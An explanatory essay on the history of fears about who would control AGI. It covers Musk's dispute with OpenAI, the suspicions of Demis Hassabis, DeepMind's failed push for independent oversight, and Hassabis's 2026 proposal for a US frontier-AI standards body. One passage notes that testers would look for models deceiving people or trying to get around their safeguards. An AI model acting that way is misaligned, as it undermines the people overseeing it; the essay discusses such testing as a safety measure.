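Keeping the non-profit still left OpenAI without the money for the hardware. According to OpenAI's 2026 post, Zilis said in early October that Musk wanted two more seats on the non-profit's board and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time. They never agreed. In his private notes of November 6, Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it to a company without him, a line that Musk's lawyers later used against OpenAI.

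By then Musk was trying to persuade OpenAI to merge with Tesla. Zilis told the jury that a seat on Tesla's board for Altman was "on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). OpenAI's leaders looked instead at an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public, which they hoped would raise $10 billion. OpenAI says Musk agreed to this in mid-January 2018, but he was against it by the end of the month.

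On January 31, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI whom Musk had hired away to Tesla the previous June, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Within an hour, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Without immediate and dramatic action, he wrote, "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance".

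Brockman replied that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, and the number of papers a laboratory publishes is a poor measure of how close it is to AGI. He thought the field had produced two major demonstrations of working systems in five years, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota program. He also disagreed with Musk about OpenAI's purpose. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. Musk cared a great deal about who won. OpenAI had to keep pace with Google to serve as a counterweight to it, but Brockman was describing circumstances in which OpenAI ought to stop.

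Late that night Karpathy gave Musk a better argument for pessimism. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and he guessed that it now spent about twice that. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had made some $20 billion in profit that year and could easily afford it. He thought the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that progress came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure. Anyone could copy a published idea almost at once, but only a rich company could run it at scale. He argued that a laboratory that published its research but could not seriously compete "might in fact be making things worse", because it was helping Google for free. Hassabis had warned Musk about open-sourcing two years earlier, but Karpathy's concern was that it benefited Google.

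Karpathy thought OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". If it became a company on its own, he argued, it would have to build a product, which would take a long time and draw effort away from research. Tesla already had the cars, onboard computers and supply chain. OpenAI could help it finish a self-driving system in two or three years, and the extra sales would pay for AI research on the scale of Google's. Musk forwarded this argument to Sutskever and Brockman on February 1 and called it exactly right. He wrote that even with Tesla, the probability of being a counterweight to Google was small but not zero.

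Karpathy worked for Musk and was hardly neutral about Tesla. OpenAI's leaders largely agreed with him about money, but they did not want to work at Tesla. In the September email, Sutskever and Brockman had objected to buying a chip company through Tesla because Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not match OpenAI's mission. A merger would have raised the same objection on a larger scale. It would also have moved their research into a company Musk ran, four months after they had refused to let him control OpenAI.

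Musk said goodbye to the staff on February 20, 2018. The public explanation, according to Fortune (2022), was a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work. That was true, but it left out the failed negotiations. OpenAI's March 2024 post says that Musk planned to build an AGI competitor inside Tesla, which would make the conflict much worse. He also told the staff that he supported them in finding their own way to raise billions of dollars.

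### Zilis's messages about Hassabis

Four days before that farewell, Zilis asked Musk by text whether she should stay friendly with OpenAI to "keep info flowing". Musk replied, "Close and friendly," but said they would try to move three or four of OpenAI's people to Tesla. He thought OpenAI had little chance of being a serious force if he concentrated on AI at Tesla.

Zilis then brought up Hassabis in messages that PC Gamer quotes. She saw a "very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". She wrote that Musk did not realise how much he could influence Hassabis directly "or otherwise slow him down". Musk answered, "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way," and suggested that they talk by phone that night.

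The messages do not specify a method, so PC Gamer reads a lot into them when it compares her to a mob boss. She had at least one lawful idea, which was to hire Hassabis. Her list of suggestions for Musk, most of them about developing AGI at Tesla, included "Find a way to get Demis," according to techyes (2026), which carries a copy of a Verge report on her testimony. Hiring Hassabis would certainly have slowed DeepMind down. But it would have been strange to hire a would-be dictator, unless she thought the danger came mostly from Google or that Musk could keep him in check.

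These were Zilis's fears, and Musk's only recorded reply to them was doubtful. Digitpatrox describes her as an OpenAI board member at the time, but she joined the board only after Musk had left, so in February she was writing as his adviser. Musk's plan to take staff from OpenAI is more revealing. If he wanted above all to stop DeepMind from controlling AGI, weakening OpenAI, the counterweight he had already paid for, made sense only if he thought Tesla had a better chance. He said it did, but he may also have preferred a counterweight of his own.

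In July Zilis passed on a rumour that some DeepMind employees talked over Twitter's private messages because they feared Hassabis might spy on their email and chats. She had also heard that part of an "inner group" met in a London coffee shop without their phones. She said she had this from Altman and another friend, and she named nobody who worked at DeepMind. Altman helped lead a laboratory that competed with DeepMind for researchers, and he and the other friend may have heard it from the same person. This hearsay is close to worthless as evidence about Hassabis, but it gives an idea of the talk about him that was reaching Musk.

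Altman was also preoccupied with Hassabis. In undated notes that PC Gamer places between 2016 and 2018, he wrote of "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever, gotta get there first". PC Gamer suggests that "brain" might refer to neural chips, but it is much more likely to mean Google Brain.

### The 0% forecast

In November 2018 Musk told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to find the money to be "an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind". He was trying to build one through Tesla instead, which he hoped had "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest". On December 17 Altman sent Musk a cheerful update, saying that OpenAI had enough money for about two years and was arranging to move its computing from Google, whose machines it had used for its experiments, to Microsoft.

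On December 26 Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He added, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis," and linked to an article about AlphaZero's success at chess, saying DeepMind was doing much more than that. OpenAI blacked out Hassabis's name in this email in its December 2024 post, although it had left his name in the "AGI dictatorship" email. The trial exhibit shows his name.

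This is much better evidence of Musk's fear than Brockman's memory of a dinner, because Musk wrote it himself and named Hassabis rather than Page or Google. It is also milder than the language Sutskever and Brockman had used. Musk thought it unfortunate that the future depended on Hassabis, but did not say what he expected Hassabis to do with it.

Altman asked for a meeting to discuss how to raise the percentage. He thought OpenAI had a good plan but was carrying it out too slowly. Musk replied that OpenAI was not a serious counterweight and "will only get further behind".

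In March 2019 OpenAI created a company under the non-profit's control and capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their money for the first investors. Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. Microsoft became the company's main source of funding. In October 2020 Altman defended the Microsoft deal to Musk by saying there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". Musk had told him nearly the same thing in 2018. Two years after Altman's defense of the deal, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Musk called "scary good". By the time of the trial, KTVU put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, and *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) called it a "for-profit juggernaut".

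Musk's 0% estimate assumed that OpenAI's resources would stay as they were. They changed, so OpenAI's success does not refute it. He was wrong, however, that OpenAI would keep falling further behind and that only Tesla could pay for a rival to Google. The rescue also led to a new version of his old worry. In May 2023, while his lawyer was arranging to inspect OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, Musk texted that he was concerned Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

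## How Hassabis has answered

Hassabis has apparently never replied in public to the charge that he might create an "AGI dictatorship". Since the email containing the phrase became public in November 2024, he has given long interviews, published an essay on governing AI and spoken at the launch of a biography of himself. PC Gamer called him an "absolutely huge" theme of the documents from the 2026 trial, but he does not seem to have responded to those either. His silence proves little, because a Google executive had little to gain by joining a quarrel between Musk and OpenAI.

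### What he has said about OpenAI's founding

Hassabis has come closest to a direct answer in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*, an interview from the World Economic Forum in Davos, published on February 11, 2026. Alyson Shontell, the magazine's editor-in-chief, suggested that Musk and Altman had joined forces because they feared DeepMind might give Google a monopoly in AI. Hassabis replied that "there's all these sort of butterfly effects that happen". He gave part of the credit to AlphaGo, which he said had fired the starting gun for the modern AI era, "including things like OpenAI". He said OpenAI's founders had watched AlphaGo's match and "wanted a piece of that action".

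AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol cannot explain why OpenAI was founded, because it took place in March 2016, three months after OpenAI's launch and more than nine months after Altman first proposed the laboratory to Musk. The match may well have spurred OpenAI on, since Musk was already anxious about DeepMind's progress that February. Hassabis's answer also described the founding in terms of ambition rather than fear, though Shontell had asked about Google's power in the market and had not mentioned anyone's doubts about him.

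Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had reported directly to Hassabis, was much blunter. Within days of the emails' release, he called most of the emails' claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish" in a statement quoted by The Decoder (2024). "We were simply scientists, figuring out intelligence," he added. He also complained that DeepMind had opened its laboratories to Musk and the others, "and they abused our openness".

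Unlike the people who wrote the emails, De Freitas had worked at DeepMind, but he was defending his own work as well as his old boss. His complaint about openness has some support, because Musk attended the safety board's meeting in August 2015 while planning a rival. His description of DeepMind's staff as simple scientists is a weaker reply, because Musk was worried about who would control AGI once the scientists had built it, and even scientists with the best intentions might have had no say in that.

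Hassabis has sometimes answered accusations about power. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused him, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "massive corporate lobbying", and said that talk of AI's threat to humanity was a way to control how governments regulated AI. In a CNBC interview carried by NBC Chicago, Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. LeCun's accusation concerned lobbying by several companies, so Hassabis's denial does not address Musk's more personal suspicion.

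### The talks with Google over independent oversight

Hassabis's actions are more informative than his statements. After the safety board's only meeting, DeepMind's founders spent roughly four years asking Google for stronger outside oversight. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* gives the fullest account of these talks.

Under one proposal, a board of nine would have overseen DeepMind, with three members from the laboratory, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each member had one vote, neither company's three members could have carried a decision alone, and the independents would have decided any disagreement between the two. Unlike Musk in his 2017 terms for OpenAI, Hassabis was asking for a board that could outvote him and his colleagues. How effective this check would have been depended on who picked the independents and whether the board could stop a project or only advise against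 it.

The founders also had a plan to raise $5 billion and leave Google. Reid Hoffman, who had attended the 2015 safety board meeting, pledged $1 billion of it. But Google owned DeepMind outright. Without its consent, the founders could have left and hoped that their researchers would follow, but they could not have taken the company's technology, so the plan made most sense as a threat.

By 2018 the terms under discussion included $15 billion over ten years. The average of $1.5 billion a year was about three times Karpathy's guess at DeepMind's annual spending excluding computing, but an independent DeepMind might still have had to ask Google for more computing power within the ten years.

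The talks ended in 2019 without an independent board, and DeepMind remained part of Google. Hassabis stopped pursuing a legal guarantee and decided to put the energy that had gone into "the trustless negotiation" into "creating real trust". A trustless arrangement works even if the parties do not trust each other. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, has since quoted Hassabis's words against him, and also quotes him as saying, "Safety isn't about governance structures."

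This was a large retreat. Hassabis had asked Google for a structure that did not depend on anyone's good intentions, much as Brockman and Sutskever had asked Musk for one, and then settled for good relations with the people in charge. He may have had no choice, because Google already owned DeepMind and did not need to give up control. Even so, he could have accepted that he would not get an independent board without concluding that safety has little to do with boards.

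### For and against Hassabis

The talks are the best evidence that Hassabis did not want sole control of AGI or plan to rule through it. He kept asking for outside oversight after the first attempt at it failed, and he spent years trying to give six of nine votes to other people.

The same plans would also have made him much more independent. A new structure would have made it harder for Google's executives to overrule him, cut his budget or dismiss him. If he had left with $5 billion, he would have answered mainly to whatever board he and his investors set up. Many of his demands would have made sense whether he was worried about humanity or tired of Google, and he could easily have been both.

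Mallaby also reports secrecy at DeepMind and talk of finishing AGI in a bunker. Such caution is reasonable, since thieves or foreign governments might try to steal a nearly finished AGI, but it makes the work hard for outsiders to oversee. If a handful of people finished AGI in a bunker, they would make the most important decisions themselves, and a board of nine would have to rely on their account of what they had built.

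The biography also covers Elixir Studios, the games company Hassabis ran before DeepMind. Elixir promised a political simulation with about a million individual citizens, but after five years it released a game set in a single city. According to a summary of the book (tianpan.co, 2026), engineers learned not to tell Hassabis what they could not do, because they knew he would not accept a refusal. He heard yes from people he trusted and became more confident as the project got into worse trouble. "You can actually over-inspire people," he said later. The story is a good argument for giving some authority over AGI to people who do not work for him, even though nobody in it is dishonest or hungry for power.

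Mallaby's account depends a good deal on Hassabis. Mallaby talked with Hassabis regularly for three years and interviewed him for more than 30 hours, and tianpan.co calls the resulting portrait "probing but largely admiring". The Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a senior fellow, says in *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that he also spoke to Hassabis's critics and rivals. Hassabis had good reason to stress his efforts to restrain Google but less reason to volunteer the bunker or the failure of Elixir, so those last two parts of the book are less likely to be flattery.

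Later events strained the trust that Hassabis had chosen over a guarantee. In 2025 Google dropped the exclusions for weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In 2026 it signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose, although more than 600 employees had signed a letter opposing it. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who resigned over the contract, says he messaged Hassabis to propose a review body, and that Hassabis sent him to two senior policy staff, who let the proposal lapse. Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles have not changed.

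DeepMind's founders had made a ban on military use a condition of the sale, so this counts seriously against Hassabis, whether he went along with the change or failed to prevent it. But it does not make him look like a dictator, since he either opposed the contract and lost or followed his employer's policy. The episode fits Musk's 2013 complaint about Google owning DeepMind better than it fits the later fear of Hassabis himself.

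### The plan to use a lead for safety

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for the forecast *AI 2027*, gave a more sympathetic explanation of Hassabis's ambitions. Windows Central reported his account, in which Hassabis planned to reach AGI first and use the lead to make it safe. Kokotajlo said Musk, Altman and Sutskever "torpedoed" the plan by starting OpenAI because they did not trust Hassabis with so much power. He said they wanted a "countervailing force" that would "not concentrate power so much on Demis' hands".

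The plan works only if the leading laboratory is far enough ahead to pause. With a two-year lead, it could stop for a year to test its system and still be first, but if it were only a month ahead, a competitor would overtake it during the same pause. A second laboratory can therefore ruin the plan even if it is just as careful as the first, because neither can risk waiting unless it trusts the other to wait too.

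There is good evidence that Hassabis wanted to be first. He told Fortune that DeepMind had set out "to be the first company to build artificial general intelligence". In a conversation at Stanford reported by McDowell (2026), he recalled pitching investors in 2010 on a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". To anyone already suspicious of him, that could sound a lot like one mind ruling the world.

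The evidence that Hassabis meant to use the lead for safety is weaker. His January 2016 email against open-sourcing is consistent with that aim, because publishing research shortens any lead. So is his concern about AI's dangers, which goes back at least to his first conversations with Musk. But Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, after these events. Although the lawsuit emails he cited support what he said about distrust, they contain Musk's and his colleagues' views of Hassabis and cannot establish what Hassabis planned to do with a lead.

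Kokotajlo's account also gives OpenAI too much blame. Facebook was building a strong AI laboratory by 2014, and Google already had Google Brain. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, for anyone to use. To keep DeepMind's lead, Hassabis would have needed Google to keep discoveries like that secret, and he did not run Google Brain until it merged with DeepMind in 2023. DeepMind might have kept its lead for longer without OpenAI, but it is hard to believe that it would have kept it until AGI.

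Even if Kokotajlo is right about everything, the plan does not fully answer Musk's objection to Hassabis. A single careful project would avoid a race in which everyone cuts corners, but it would also leave one group to decide when AGI was safe enough and what to do with it. As in the argument over open-sourcing, the choice between a single project and competing ones depends largely on how suddenly one expects AI to improve.

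### Who should control AGI

Hassabis's recent proposals rely on rules and cooperation between laboratories, but he has been pessimistic about both. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement, he said that rules for AI only work when most nations agree to them. "Just look at climate," he added, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). At the launch of Mallaby's book in April 2026, he spoke of a "gnawing feeling" that "getting AGI safely over the line for humanity" mattered much more than the commercial race. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected this to be very hard given current world politics.

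On July 14, 2026, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed that the United States set up a standards body for the most capable AI models. He modelled it on FINRA, the organisation that American brokers fund and that polices them under government supervision. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

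A coordinated slowdown would serve the purpose that a long lead was meant to serve in Kokotajlo's account, because a laboratory would not need to be far ahead to stop if the others stopped too. Hassabis does not make this connection himself, but he writes that the field is in an "extremely intense" race and is not giving itself enough time.

The essay says only that the standards body's board would include independent experts. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis went further and said that independents should be a majority. They would have had only a third of the seats on the board he once proposed for DeepMind. He told Axios that the heads of the other major laboratories agreed with him in broad terms, and Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, named Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those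 who praised the idea. Amodei has gone further than Hassabis and asked for an agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

The plan only partly addresses the danger of an AGI dictatorship, because most of its tests apply to models a company wants to release. Someone trying to gain absolute power through AGI might prefer not to release it. Aaron Scher, a researcher who wants to halt work on superintelligence, objected that much of the risk comes from models companies use internally. He also doubted that such a body could enforce a slowdown. Industry would provide most of the body's money, which leaves it open to the kind of capture LeCun had complained about.

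Hassabis also writes that questions about values, purpose and how an economy should work when AI has made most things plentiful "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". This does not answer Musk, because Hassabis does not say who should own AGI or whether a company like Google should be allowed to.

### From chief executive to chairman

Three weeks after publishing the essay, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind. Google announced the change on August 5, 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), a message to staff from Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google's *Featured authors* page now lists him as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He handed over "day-to-day operational responsibilities", according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), and told staff he felt AGI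 was "close at hand".

Google's spokesperson described this as an expanded role, with more time for science and long-term strategy. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) discussed it alongside Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that chief scientist Jeff Dean was leaving at the same time to start a company. Three DeepMind engineers anonymously told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that DeepMind was losing some of its independence without a chief executive of its own. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".
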